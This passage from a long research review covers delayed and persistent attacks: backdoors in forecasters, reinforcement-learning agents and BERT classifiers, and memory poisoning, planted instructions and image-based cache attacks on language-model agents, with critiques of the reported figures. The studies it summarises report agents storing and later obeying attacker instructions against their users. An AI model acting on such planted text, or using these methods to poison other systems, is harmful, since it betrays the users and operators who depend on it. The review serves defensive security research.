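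The attack chooses those steps using a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next reading with a set probability. With a target rate of 10%, it attacks when the current interval is among the widest tenth of recent intervals, and then computes the perturbation with a standard gradient method.

The comparison attack altered about the same share of steps without using the intervals. The forecaster's root mean squared error under INTARG was up to 2.17 times that under the comparison attack on data from one household, and up to 2.42 times on data from 25 others. INTARG was also harder to detect. With the fast gradient sign method at the smallest budget, a detector of altered inputs had an F1 score of 0.165 against INTARG on the single household, compared with 0.369 against the comparison attack. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were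 correct.

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe the attacked steps as those where the model is most confident. But a wide interval normally means that the next reading is hard to predict. Since they measured the error only at attacked steps, INTARG may score higher partly because it selects minutes when the model would have done badly even without an attack.

The results at different budgets support this suspicion. With the fast gradient sign method on the single household, tripling the budget from 0.05 to 0.15 roughly doubled the comparison attack's error, from 0.117 to 0.237. INTARG's error rose only from 0.253 to 0.297, as one would expect if much of it did not come from the perturbation. The unattacked error at the same steps would show how much of it did.

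Measuring only the attacked steps also leaves out any harm that an altered reading might do to the next few forecasts while it stays in the window.

### Why late perturbations should work best

Suppose an attacker wants to spoil the forecast made at time K. The newest reading in the input window often affects the forecast most, because many series change gradually. In the example with L = 4, adding 10 to the newest reading moves the forecast by 4, while adding 10 to the oldest moves it by 1. The attacker should therefore wait until just before K. In a closed loop, an early perturbation can compensate for the delay by leading the agent into a different situation, but this can't happen with an open-loop forecaster, because its forecasts don't affect its later inputs.

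Timing matters less if the attacker wants to damage all the forecasts equally. In the same example, a false reading moves four forecasts by a total of 10 no matter when it enters the window, except near the end of the series, where fewer forecasts remain for it to affect.

*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined which input positions most affect the loss in six models pretrained on large collections of series so that they can forecast new ones without further training. The tests used eight datasets and mostly input windows of 128 readings. For each window, the paper identified the 25 readings where the loss had the largest gradient. These were mostly near the end of the window, next to the first step of the forecast. One model, Moirai, was also sensitive at certain fixed positions, possibly because it reads its input in blocks.

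A gradient describes only very small changes, so this is not a direct comparison of early and late attacks. Zhang and colleagues then targeted the end of the window by default whenever an attacker could alter only part of it. Projected gradient descent raised the error of the most vulnerable model, TimesFM, by 15 to 49 times its original size, depending on the dataset. It never raised TimeMoE's error by more than 81%. But TimeMoE's design may obstruct gradients, since an attack that used only queries did more damage to it on every dataset than projected gradient descent did.

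The effect of a longer window is unclear. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened it from 128 to 512 readings and let the attacker alter half the readings, the error under attack grew more than sevenfold. Su and colleagues altered the whole window of a different model and found that the attack weakened as the window grew from 48 to 120 readings.

Seasonal patterns are an exception to the preference for late perturbations. If an hourly model predicts each hour by copying the reading from 24 hours earlier, a new false reading has no effect on the next 23 forecasts and completely determines the 24th. The attack window stays open during this time because the reading is still in the model's input window, but an operator would see only normal forecasts until the bad one. Most models mix recent and seasonal information, so a false reading would probably cause a small error at first and a larger one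 a day later.

### Keeping early forecasts accurate

A convincing late-horizon attack would leave the early predictions accurate and spoil a chosen later one. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this. In some experiments, they took the model's own forecast, shifted one part of it, and used the result as the attack's target. A score of 1 means the attacked forecast matched the target, 0 means it came no closer than the original forecast, and a negative score means it ended further away. The table gives the average scores for projected gradient descent.

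| Model | Last quarter shifted | First quarter shifted | Last half shifted | First half shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Moirai | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| TimeMoE | −3.76 | −3.85 | −1.54 | −1.70 |
| UniTS | −6.16 | −5.98 | −2.61 | −2.51 |

Only TimesFM's forecasts moved noticeably towards the target. UniTS's forecasts were about seven times as far from the target after the attack as before it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models rely on the surrounding context, which makes it difficult to change one part of a forecast without disturbing the rest.

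That may be true, but it cannot fully explain the negative scores. An attacker who changed nothing would score 0, so a score of −6 suggests a problem with the optimisation or the scoring. Shifting the first quarter failed about as badly as shifting the last, so the error's delay does not seem to cause the difficulty. The score also combines all the steps, so TimesFM's 0.29 could hide considerable errors in the three quarters that were supposed to stay the same.

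An attacker who can tamper with training can cause selective errors. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a forecaster output a chosen pattern at specified future positions while its other predictions remain highly accurate. No published evasion attack appears to have done this to a normally trained forecaster and reported errors at early and late steps separately.

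The equivalent experiment for carry-over errors also seems to be missing. An attacker would alter one reading, or a short run of them, so that the next several forecasts stay accurate and a chosen later one fails. Hourly data with a strong daily pattern would be a good place to start, with the failure set for 24 hours after the change. Random changes of the same size to the same readings would give the base rate of delayed failures, since a model that copies yesterday's values will repeat any false reading a day later.

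## Backdoors whose effect comes after the trigger

An evasion attacker is limited to the memory a model already has, but an attacker who trains or supplies the model can shape that memory. The attacker can reward a network during training for remembering a particular input and acting on it later, or add a component that keeps count. The trigger can be an ordinary object in plain view, because its effect comes from the training, not from a carefully computed perturbation.

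### Long triggers and late effects

A trigger can take several steps. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for reinforcement learning, distinguishes instant triggers, such as changes to a single step, from sequential triggers, which are patterns over several steps. In *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), the trigger can be a particular sequence of moves by an opponent, and the policy plays normally until the opponent completes it.

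Someone who starts timing at the opponent's first move will see a delay. But the attacker is still supplying the trigger during that time, so the attack window is open. A delayed effect requires a gap after the last step of the trigger, as in the last row of this table of invented timings:

| Kind of backdoor | Trigger present | Wrong behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Instant trigger | Step 10 | Step 10 |
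| Trigger spread over several steps | Steps 10–14 | Step 14 |
| Persistent effect | Step 10 | Step 10 onwards |
| Delayed effect | Step 10 | Steps 70–79 |

The policy has to remember the start of the five-step pattern for four steps to recognise it. It then has to remember for 60 steps that the trigger appeared, and behave normally until the delayed effect. *Plan2Cleanse* treats the trigger's status as part of the environment's state, so the policy is memoryless in its formal model. A real network still needs memory unless its current observation reveals that status.

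### Two policies in one network

Yang and colleagues wanted a trigger that has to appear only briefly, since one that must stay in view is easier to notice. Their agent started at the bottom of a grid with randomly placed holes and saw only the three-by-three block of cells around it. The user's destination was at the top right, and the attacker's was at the top left. Some training episodes were normal, but in others the trigger, a coloured patch, appeared at a random step, and from then on the agent was rewarded for reaching the attacker's destination. A single LSTM network learned both policies and when to switch between them.

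The user might get the finished model from a marketplace or a contractor and would presumably test it on ordinary grids. The backdoored agent and a clean agent with the same architecture each reached the user's destination in 93% to 95% of 1,000 trials on the type of grid used in training, which had 17 by 17 cells and 30 holes. The table gives percentage success rates on other grids. When the patch is present, success means reaching the attacker's destination.

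| Grid | Holes | Clean agent, no patch | Backdoored agent, no patch | Backdoored agent, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 92.8 | 94.6 | 54.9 |
| 15 × 15 | 15 | 98.6 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| 23 × 23 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 23 × 23 | 23 | 99.4 | 88.5 | 99.3 |
| 27 × 27 | 27 | 99.8 | 79.5 | 99.6 |

The attack worked well except on some of the smaller grids, where Yang and colleagues suspect that the LSTM had not settled by the time the patch appeared. But on the largest grids, the backdoored agent also did noticeably worse without the patch. On the empty 23-by-23 grid, it went to the attacker's destination without seeing the patch. All trials on an empty grid are identical, so the 1,000 trials there repeat a single failure. The 100% success rate with the patch on that grid is no evidence that the attack worked, because the agent would have gone to the same place anyway. How often the agent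 did this without the patch on the other grids is unknown, since the published figures do not separate trips to the attacker's destination from falls into holes.

### A switch in the hidden state

To find out how the agent remembered the patch, Yang and colleagues ran both agents 350 times with a patch at step 12 and 350 times without one. In both agents, some units jumped when the patch appeared and soon returned to normal, while others hardly changed. Only the backdoored agent had units that left their normal range and stayed outside it.

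When the researchers changed the values of some of these units by hand, the agent switched destinations but still avoided the holes. This is good evidence that a few units store the goal and the rest of the network handles navigation. The units that store the goal seem to work like the one-number memory with two stable values, where pushing the number past the midpoint once has a permanent effect.

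Ordinary observations can also flip the units that act as the backdoor's switch. On the empty grid, the stored value changed between steps 23 and 30, although no patch was visible. In another run, the patch had set the switch, but the value dropped back at about step 20 and the agent missed the attacker's destination. Yang and colleagues regard such sequences of common observations as a kind of adversarial example. If they are, a backdoor gives evasion attackers a target that the clean agent in this experiment lacked. A clean agent might still develop similar units for a task that requires a long-term goal, such as taking a long detour out of a dead end.

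### The untested incubation period

Yang and colleagues compare the trigger to a virus with an incubation period. An agent might see the trigger, carry on as normal, and change its behaviour only when it faces a critical decision. The user would then struggle to identify which input caused the failure.

None of their experiments tests a delayed response to the trigger. Training gave the agent the attacker's reward from the moment the patch appeared, so it had no incentive to wait, and in the demonstration it headed for the attacker's destination after step 12. The user's loss comes later, when the agent reaches the wrong corner, but an observer could have seen it leave its usual route well before then. As with the wrong turn in the maze, only the outcome is delayed. The experiment shows persistence, and the attacker can choose when to show the patch, but there is no dormancy period after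 the agent sees it.

### Failing before the memory fades

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) describes backdoors in agents that control simulated bodies in two-player games, such as sumo or a race past an opponent to a finish line. The trigger is the opponent's behaviour, which in the main experiments was to stand still for a while. The researchers expected the victim's memory of the trigger to be a problem, because they assumed that an LSTM can remember for hundreds of steps at most and that its memory gradually fades. They therefore designed the victim to fail quickly.

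The researchers first trained a policy to lose as fast as possible, then trained one LSTM to imitate a winning policy before the trigger and the losing policy after it. The table compares the losing policy with a player that does nothing, and gives the backdoored agent's win rates.

| Game | Steps to lose, inactive player | Steps to lose, trained loser | Wins, no trigger | Wins, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
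| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 266 | 223 | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Run to Goal (two-legged) | 110 | 54 | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 72 | 63 | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Sumo | 61 | 40 | 28.1% | 10.9% |

The trigger reduced wins by 17 to 37 percentage points, but in the two-legged race it also reduced the victim's losses, from 52.2% to 20.8%. Ties made up 69.3% of the triggered races, and some may have come from the opponent's pause rather than the backdoor. Testing a clean agent against the same pausing opponent would show how many, but the published baseline is a match between two normal agents.

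Longer triggers usually worked better. In the four-legged race, the victim won 40.9% of its games with a five-step pause and 5.0% with a 100-step pause. This is consistent with the victim's memory of the trigger fading, though a longer pause is also easier to recognise. A longer pause also leaves less time for a delayed effect, because most games in a sample of 500 lasted only 60 to 70 steps. In Sumo, the opponent paused late, about 60 steps into the match, because a match without contact is a tie, and the victim still tried to fail immediately.

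Wang, Javed and colleagues chose their design partly because they expected the victim model's memory of the trigger to fade, but they did not measure how long that memory lasted.

### A pattern followed by a temporary effect

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, objected to Yang and colleagues' permanent switch because a lasting effect is easy to notice. Their agent, a deep Q-network with two LSTM layers, assigns computing jobs to ten virtual machines. The trigger is a pattern of differences between successive job requests, so it does not appear in any single request. One four-step trigger makes the agent schedule badly for seven steps, and a six-step trigger does so for three.

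Averaged across four triggers and five workloads, the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time. Without a trigger, the backdoored agents achieved 97.8% of a clean agent's performance. The trigger is a pattern spread over several steps, and the effect begins at the last of these steps, with no gap, and persists in a limited way. Some of the harm also persists in the state of the environment. When two attacks came close together, the second tended to cause longer waits, apparently because the queues had not recovered from the first.

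Yu and colleagues limited both the trigger and its effect to ten steps because a longer memory would need a more complex network and more training. In an additional run, however, they set the effect to last 42 steps and it did more harm than the shorter one, so the memory did not fail at ten steps.

### Effects that outlast their training

The longest-lasting effects in a sequential model come from the *TrojanWorld* experiments of Huang, Liang and colleagues, in which the trigger, a magenta sphere, appears for 16% of an episode. The attacker alters only the agent's world model, not its policy or planner. After the sphere appears, the corrupted world model represents the situation so that the unaltered policy or planner picks the attacker's action.

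The table shows how far the agent's actions are from the attacker's chosen action after the sphere has gone, with 0 meaning an exact match. The figures in brackets are for agents without a backdoor. Each entry is an average over two tasks.

| Set of tasks | DreamerV3 | R2-Dreamer | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | 0.14 (0.96) | 0.03 (0.95) | 0.87 (0.88) |
| MetaWorld | 0.25 (0.89) | 0.25 (0.93) | 0.70 (0.78) |
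| MyoSuite | 0.02 (1.03) | 0.01 (1.14) | Not tested |
| RoboDesk | 0.31 (1.15) | 0.38 (1.17) | 0.98 (1.03) |

In all four sets, the two recurrent agents stayed much closer to the attacker's action than clean agents did. TD-MPC2, which had a shorter memory and was trained less for persistence, mostly returned to normal. Its distance from the attacker's action was only 0.09 to 0.42 while the sphere was visible, which shows that it had learned the backdoor. On one task, TD-MPC2 lost about 18% of its return, but it lost 99.8% when the sphere stayed in view for the whole episode.

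The duration of the effect in DreamerV3 is more surprising, because training had rewarded the attacker's action for only eight steps after the sphere vanished. In *Finger Spin*, a task in which the agent spins an object with a simulated finger, the sphere appeared at the midpoint of the episode and stayed visible for 80 steps. For all of the roughly 170 steps that remained, the agent's actions pointed in nearly the attacker's direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Without the sphere, at most 0.05% of the agent's actions came within 0.10 of the target, so this was not chance. On two other tasks the similarity declined gradually, averaging 0.73 and 0.70 over the rest of the episode.

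Short training for persistence can produce a much longer effect. Huang, Liang and colleagues suggest that the hidden state enters a region associated with the attacker's action and tends to stay there, although they caution that their two-dimensional plots do not prove this. Feedback from the environment could also sustain the effect. The attacker's action may put the body in an unusual position, and the corrupted model may respond to that position by repeating the action.

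Some persistence also arose without training for it. In a drawer-opening task, DreamerV3's distance after the trigger was removed was 0.27 with persistence training and 0.61 without it, compared with 0.89 for a clean agent. In *Finger Spin*, however, omitting this training removed most of the persistence. All these experiments took place in simulation. Training rewarded the attacker's action while the sphere was still visible, so the effect outlasts the trigger but starts without a delay.

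### Remembering and waiting

These results suggest that a trained network can retain information about a trigger long enough to support a long delay. Timing the action is a separate problem. A switch with two stable values doesn't record how much time has passed, because its state is the same 20 steps after the trigger as it is 60 steps after.

A fading trace of the trigger records how long ago it appeared, but the trace soon becomes hard to read. If it starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its value at each step, it is 0.122 after 20 steps and 0.109 after 21. After 60 steps it is 0.0018, and after 61 it is 0.0016, so the network would have to detect a difference of 0.0002 to act at exactly the right step. An LSTM could in principle count steps instead, by adding a fixed amount to its cell state at each one, but it would have to learn to do so from a reward that arrives long after the trigger.

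An agent could implement the incubation period that Yang and colleagues proposed by remembering that the trigger had appeared and waiting for a recognisable situation, such as a junction, instead of counting steps. The attacker would then choose the situation in which the agent fails, but not the exact time. To test this, an experimenter would show the trigger early and check that the agent acted as it did in a run without the trigger until it reached the junction. They would then compare how often the agent chose wrongly there with and without the trigger. None of the experiments on policies described here made that comparison.

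### A counter added to the model

In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers based on BERT, a pretrained language model, in four tasks, including judging sentiment and detecting abusive language. They added a module that counts inputs containing the trigger, a combination of two rare character strings, so the classifier did not have to learn the delay. While the count is low, the module hides the trigger from the rest of the model, which classifies the text normally. After about 500 inputs with the trigger, the module forces the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears.

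| Data | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model | Attack success once active |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL | 96.3% | 95.5% | 99.2% |
| SST-2 | 92.5% | 91.9% | 98.7% |
| OffensEval | 85.2% | 84.6% | 99.8% |
| Twitter | 95.1% | 94.2% | 100% |

The paper's summary gives accuracy on clean text as above 94%, but this is true of only two of the four datasets. The drop in accuracy compared with a clean model is more informative, and it was below one percentage point in every case. The high success rate is unsurprising, because the module shifts the classifier's scores by far more than their normal range.

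The delay worked. The attack almost never succeeded before the 400th trigger, occasionally did between the 400th and 500th, and nearly always did after that. The paper's formula gives a threshold of 22 triggers with the settings listed in its sensitivity test, but the plotted results change at 500. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, which is probably a misprint.

The attack still has no delayed effect in the sense used for sequential models, because it causes harm only when the current input contains the trigger. The earlier triggers matter, since the same input would cause no harm in a freshly loaded model. Together they resemble one trigger spread over hundreds of inputs. Unlike Yang and colleagues' experiment, the attack has a period in which the trigger appears and nothing goes wrong.

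The attack begins only if the counter survives the quiet period, and by default the count returns to zero whenever someone reloads the model. Ding and colleagues give the example of a financial chatbot that answers a common question honestly for months, then recommends a fraudulent share after receiving the question 10,000 times. If the chatbot received the question 2,000 times a week and its operator restarted it every weekend, the attack would never begin.

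The experiment also provides little evidence about sequential decisions. The texts are separate cases, and the classifier's answer to one does not affect the next. Only the added module, not BERT, retains information between texts, so the results do not show that a trained policy could learn to delay its response to a trigger.

Ding and colleagues say their work is the first to systematically challenge the assumption that a backdoor acts as soon as its trigger appears, and the first to show empirically that timing is a viable means of attack. This claim is too strong, because Yang and colleagues had proposed an incubation period in 2019 and demonstrated effects that continue after the trigger has gone. Ding and colleagues discuss earlier backdoors that reappear after further training, but do not cite that work. They may well be the first to make a text classifier's backdoor wait for a set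 number of triggers while the classifier is in use.

They also argue that a delay would let attackers use common words as triggers, since the model could encounter them many times without misbehaving. The experiments used only rare strings, because the usual measures of accuracy and attack success don't work when most ordinary texts contain the trigger. Even if the delay worked, a common trigger would corrupt a large share of the model's answers once the attack began, and someone would probably notice quickly.

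An agent with lasting storage could avoid the reset that limits this counter. *Stateful Agent Backdoor* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor for language-model agents that keeps its state in components that persist between sessions. A single trigger starts the attack, which then advances by itself over several sessions.

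## Delayed attacks on language-model agents with memory

A language-model agent reads a request, then repeatedly calls tools, such as a web browser or an email program, and reads the results until it has finished the task. Many agents also keep notes from one conversation to the next, so someone who can place text or an image where an agent will read it may influence what the agent does much later. Unlike the backdoor that counts its triggers, this attack requires no control over the model's training or code.

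### Three places where influence can last

In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an agent with an equation of this form:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), r(t))

Here s(t) is the state that the agent carries into request t, and r(t) records everything that happens during that request. A recurrent network updates its hidden state in the same way, but a single step of the agent can include dozens of tool calls. The state can have three parts.

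The first kind of memory is the conversation still in the model's context. Unlike a change in the one-number memory, an old message there doesn't fade, and the attack window lasts as long as the message remains.

The second is the key-value cache. A Transformer stores two vectors per token in each layer, a key and a value, and uses them to process later tokens without reprocessing the whole conversation. Each token's vectors depend on the tokens before it, so they can retain information about an image that the system has since removed. The cache is the closest equivalent to a hidden state, but it grows with every token, whereas Mamba's hidden state has a fixed size and a few new tokens can overwrite it.

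The third is the store of notes that the agent keeps between sessions. Unlike a hidden state, which takes part in every update, a note has no effect until the system retrieves it and adds it to the model's input. The attack therefore stays dormant without extra work by the attacker, but it fails if the system never retrieves the note. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that memory systems often summarise or rewrite what they store, so the harmful meaning has to survive, but the attacker's exact words do not.

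### Writing, retrieving and using a false memory

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, split an attack through stored notes into stages. If M is the set of stored memories and U is the user's request with any attached document, then

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

W writes new memories, R retrieves the ones that seem relevant to a later request U′, and G generates the response y. The attacker controls only the document. The attack succeeds if W stores a false memory about the user, R retrieves it in a later conversation, and G acts on it.

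The researchers tested the writing stage on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. Five hundred of the memories concerned the assistant's conversational behaviour, such as a supposed preference for a brand, and 200 concerned actions, such as how to handle files. For the later stages, they placed 400 false memories among harmless ones and started a new conversation without the document. Half of the new requests were on a topic related to the false memory.

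The table gives the rates, in percent, for related requests when the assistant itself decides what to store. The "used" rate covers only cases where the memory was in the model's input. The product is the three rates multiplied together.

| Model | Behaviour: written | Retrieved | Used | Product | Actions: written | Retrieved | Used | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 94 | 42 | 39 | 97.0 | 98 | 83 | 79 |
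| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 92 | 54 | 50 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 91 | 69 | 40 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 90 | 83 | 66 | 67.0 | 95 | 89 | 57 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0 | 91 | 78 | 67 | 81.0 | 95 | 82 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 95 | 85 | 78 | 88.5 | 95 | 80 | 67 |

For false memories about behaviour in GPT-5.5, the product is 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 = 0.50. The near-perfect write rate is therefore a poor predictor of the final risk. GPT-5.4 stored almost every false memory about behaviour but had the lowest product, because it often ignored those memories afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored almost no false memories about actions, but used them 60% of the time when the researchers supplied them.

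Multiplying the stage rates gives the true end-to-end rate only if each rate is measured on the cases that passed the previous stage. Pulipaka and colleagues also report end-to-end rates of 41.0% to 73.9% for behaviour and 3.0% to 66.0% for actions. The behaviour figures are close to the products. For actions, GPT-5.4's product of 79% is well above the highest published rate. So few of its cases failed at the first two stages that its end-to-end rate on the same cases should be at least about 75%. The two sets of figures therefore probably come from partly different cases or settings.

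End-to-end success falls sharply when the later request is unrelated to the false memory, to between 0% and 1% for behaviour and between 0% and 5% for actions. For behaviour, the system retrieved the memory 3% to 8% of the time, and models used it in at most 6% of cases even when it was in their input. This is good evidence of dormancy, because the assistant would behave normally in unrelated conversations. The attacker chooses the topic that triggers the effect but doesn't control when the user raises it.

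The write rate also depends on the memory system. When a separate program decided what to store, the write rate for behaviour fell to 75.0% for GPT-5.5, 78.8% for Kimi-K2.6 and 13.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, the attack planted its memory in 24 of 25 attempts on each. The researchers chose these attempts from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result shows that the attack works on real products, but not how often.

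### How long a planted instruction lasts

The experiments in *Hidden in Memory* close the attack window by starting a new conversation, but they do not vary how much happens between the attack and its effect. The benchmark of Li and colleagues does vary this. Its 1,896 test cases also compare attacks stored in the conversation, in a memory module, and in "skills", which are reusable instructions that an agent keeps for particular tasks. An attack counts as successful only if it does no harm during the request that plants it and achieves its goal during a later one.

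The attacker plants false information, a dormant instruction, or an instruction that requires the agent to ask the user for missing details. The table gives average success rates over seven models. In the first row, the attack must work within a single request.

| Where the content is kept | Instruction | Instruction needing details | False information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (single request) | 8.8% | 0.5% | 14.1% |
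| Conversation | 27.0% | 25.7% | 68.9% |
| Memory | 32.4% | 31.5% | 40.7% |
| Skills | 39.2% | 39.0% | 58.8% |

Agents that rarely obeyed a malicious instruction immediately were much more likely to obey it one request later. Here too, many attacks failed after the first stage. Agents updated their memory in 84.1% of the runs with a planted instruction but carried out the instruction in only 32.4%.

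In most of these tests, the harmful request came directly after the planting one, in the same session, so the original text was apparently still in the conversation, even in the tests of memory and skills. These results are therefore not delayed effects in the strict sense. A follow-up test avoided this problem by taking runs in which Qwen3.5-Plus had stored the planted instruction in memory without carrying it out, and making another request in a new session. Total success rose from 41.0% to 85.6% of the runs that had stored the instruction, so about three quarters of the earlier failures now succeeded. For instructions stored as skills, it rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%. These totals count success on either attempt, so they overstate the success rate of a single attempt, but the new successes must have come from the stored instructions.

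In the tests with false information, the researchers also inserted harmless requests before the harmful one. As the harmful request moved from second to twentieth place, the success rate of attacks through the conversation fell from 62.7% to 40.7%, while the rate for attacks through skills fell only from 68.5% to 63.1%.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a single malicious tool result over longer periods in five memory systems used with the model GPT-5.6-Luna. The attack entered in the first session, and every later session started with an empty conversation. The table shows results for payloads optimised for each system, in series of 3 to 35 sessions on similar tasks.

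| Memory system | Stored | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later sessions that carried it out | Runs with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

Graphiti stored the instruction every time but seldom retrieved it, probably because it searches for facts extracted from a session rather than the session's full text. Letta keeps some notes permanently in the model's input. The instruction succeeded at least once in only half of Letta's runs, but in those runs it seems to have affected nearly every later session.

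If an agent carries out a planted instruction, the memory system may store a record of that session, which contains another copy of the instruction. In A-MEM, 63% of the sessions that retrieved the instruction retrieved at least one copy written after the first session. In the one-number memory, each copy is another push in the same direction, so the instruction's influence need not fade.

The attack's effect usually faded, however. In mixed series of up to 60 sessions, both retrieval and success were lower after 30 sessions than in the first ten for every system except Letta, where success stayed at about 15%. Competition from other notes had a larger effect. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, Letta's retrieval rate fell from 56% to 8% and the attack never succeeded. Memora had the highest remaining success rate, at 5% of later sessions, although 45% of its runs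 still contained at least one success. An attack may therefore last much longer on a new assistant than on one that has been used for months.

These experiments measure whether planted instructions persist, but do not test whether they stay dormant at first. In 4% to 26% of runs, the optimised instructions also took effect in the session that planted them, and the benchmark does not require the agent to behave normally before it does harm.

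### Measuring dormancy

*MemPoison*, by Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), tests dormancy more directly. Its 1,227 cases include single false records, false conclusions split across several harmless-looking records, and records meant to affect the agent only in a particular situation, such as when it writes a monthly report. The tests covered ten models and three kinds of memory store, which kept text as chunks, separate facts, or layered summaries.

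Without defences, the models gave the attacker's answer in 45.4% of cases with a single false record, 51.7% with a split conclusion and 76.7% with a conditional record. With clean memory, they almost never gave it; 94.4% of their answers were correct and almost all the rest were mixed or unclear.

To measure dormancy, the researchers removed a conditional record from the model's input and checked how far the answer moved away from the attacker's, both in the situation that should trigger the record and in an ordinary one. The average influence was 0.414 in the triggering situation, and the average difference between the two situations was 0.242. If both averages cover the same cases, the influence in ordinary situations was about 0.17, or roughly 40% of the influence in the triggering situation, so the records were only partly dormant. Part of the 0.17 may be normal variation between answers,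 which the researchers could estimate by removing a harmless record instead.

Gao and colleagues also traced where attacks failed when filters checked each record before storing it. The filters blocked 40% of single false records, and 26% still caused a wrong answer. Split conclusions mostly failed later, with 39% passing the filters but never having all their pieces retrieved together. When all the pieces were retrieved together, they caused a wrong answer 84% of the time. Conditional records were the hardest to stop, and 47% still caused harm. The benchmark asks the test question without any sessions in between, so dormancy in it depends on the situation, not on elapsed time.

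### An image that waits for a question

An attack can also wait within one conversation. Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, altered images so that a model would describe them correctly and chat normally, but give the attacker's answer when the user asked about a chosen topic, such as which share to buy. They changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, an l-infinity budget that makes the alteration hard to see. The attacker needs white-box access and chooses the image that maximises

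log p(normal answer | first question, image) + log p(target answer | k earlier turns, chosen question, image)

The first term rewards normal behaviour at the start, like the early weight in Joe and colleagues' time-window objective. The attacker also varies the number of earlier turns, k, during optimisation so that the image works after conversations of different lengths. Without either feature, the attack failed almost completely after the first turn.

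An attempt counted as successful only if the target answer appeared at the right time and nothing related to it appeared earlier. The attack succeeded on three openly available models. The optimisation used at most eight turns, but some images still worked after more than 25 turns and 10,000 tokens.

This is strong evidence of dormancy but not of persistence. The image stays in the model's input throughout the conversation, so the attack window is still open when the wrong answer appears. In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) found that the original attack's success rate fell to 0% when the model could no longer attend to the image. The image had been acting directly on the final answer, and nothing stored during the earlier turns, when the model behaved normally, could replace it.

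They then optimised images for persistence by calculating the loss on the target answer with the image hidden. The image could reduce this loss only by changing the keys and values computed for later tokens while it was still visible. In the stricter test, where the image was visible only during the first turn, the attack succeeded about 80% to 90% of the time for two target answers and 40% to 60% for two others. The new images were both dormant and persistent, so they produced a delayed effect in the full sense, whereas the original image was dormant but not persistent.

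A further experiment confirmed which part of the state carried the effect. The researchers processed the same conversation with the altered image and with the original one, which gave them two caches for identical text. They then combined parts of the two caches, using only cases in which the full attack had worked. For images visible only in the first turn, the results were:

| First turn's cache | Later turns' cache | Target answer |
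|---|---|---|
| Altered image | Altered image | 100% |
| Altered image | Original image | 76% |
| Original image | Altered image | 0% |
| Original image | Original image | 0% |

The text was the same in every row, so the wording of the earlier replies cannot explain the difference. Most of the influence was in the states from the first turn, which remained in place during later turns.

The effect weakened as conversations grew longer, but optimising the images over longer conversations helped. Images optimised with up to 12 intermediate turns still worked in 85% of cases after 100 turns, compared with 50% for those optimised with up to six. For these figures, Dobre and colleagues kept the best of three versions of each image; the averages over all versions were 42% and 23%. The image remained visible until just before the final question, so the attack did not have to last for 100 turns without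 it.

The attack can also work after the conversation's text is removed. In another test, the model saw the image only in the first turn and later wrote a summary of the conversation. It then continued with only the system prompt, the summary and its cache. The best versions of the attack still succeeded 70% of the time, although the summary did not contain the target answer.

### Late failures without an attacker

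Agents also fail late without being attacked, and these failures provide a base rate for delayed attacks. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned 620 scientific problems into tasks of 3 to 13 turns and introduced plausible errors, such as a wrong citation or altered data. They ran each of eight models with and without the error, and defined the onset of failure as the first turn at which the run with the error became worse in its facts, reasoning or progress.

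The delay depended on the kind of error. Of the failures caused by a false citation, 74% appeared at least two turns later, as did 58% of those caused by altered data, probably because a false figure does no visible harm until a later calculation uses it. Failures were immediate in 94% of cases caused by changed terminology and 82% of those caused by a contradiction between steps. Of the failures that spread beyond the turn where they began, 83% lasted until the end of the task.

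The false information usually remained in the conversation, so these results show that an attack can be dormant, but not that it can take effect after the attack window has closed. Lyu and colleagues ran every condition three times, so comparing the undisturbed runs with each other would show how many of the late failures were due to chance.

Several kinds of error did more damage when they came later, perhaps because the agent had less time to correct them. For example, a misleading suggestion about the method lowered accuracy by about 31 points when it came early and 37 when it came late.

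In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) examined failures that occurred without deliberate disturbance. The data came from 22 models that attempted 108 long tasks three times each. Lee compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, and measured how closely each run's choice of tools matched the tools used in most of the successful runs. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

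| Share of run completed | Successful minus failed runs |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 |
| 25% | 0.011 |
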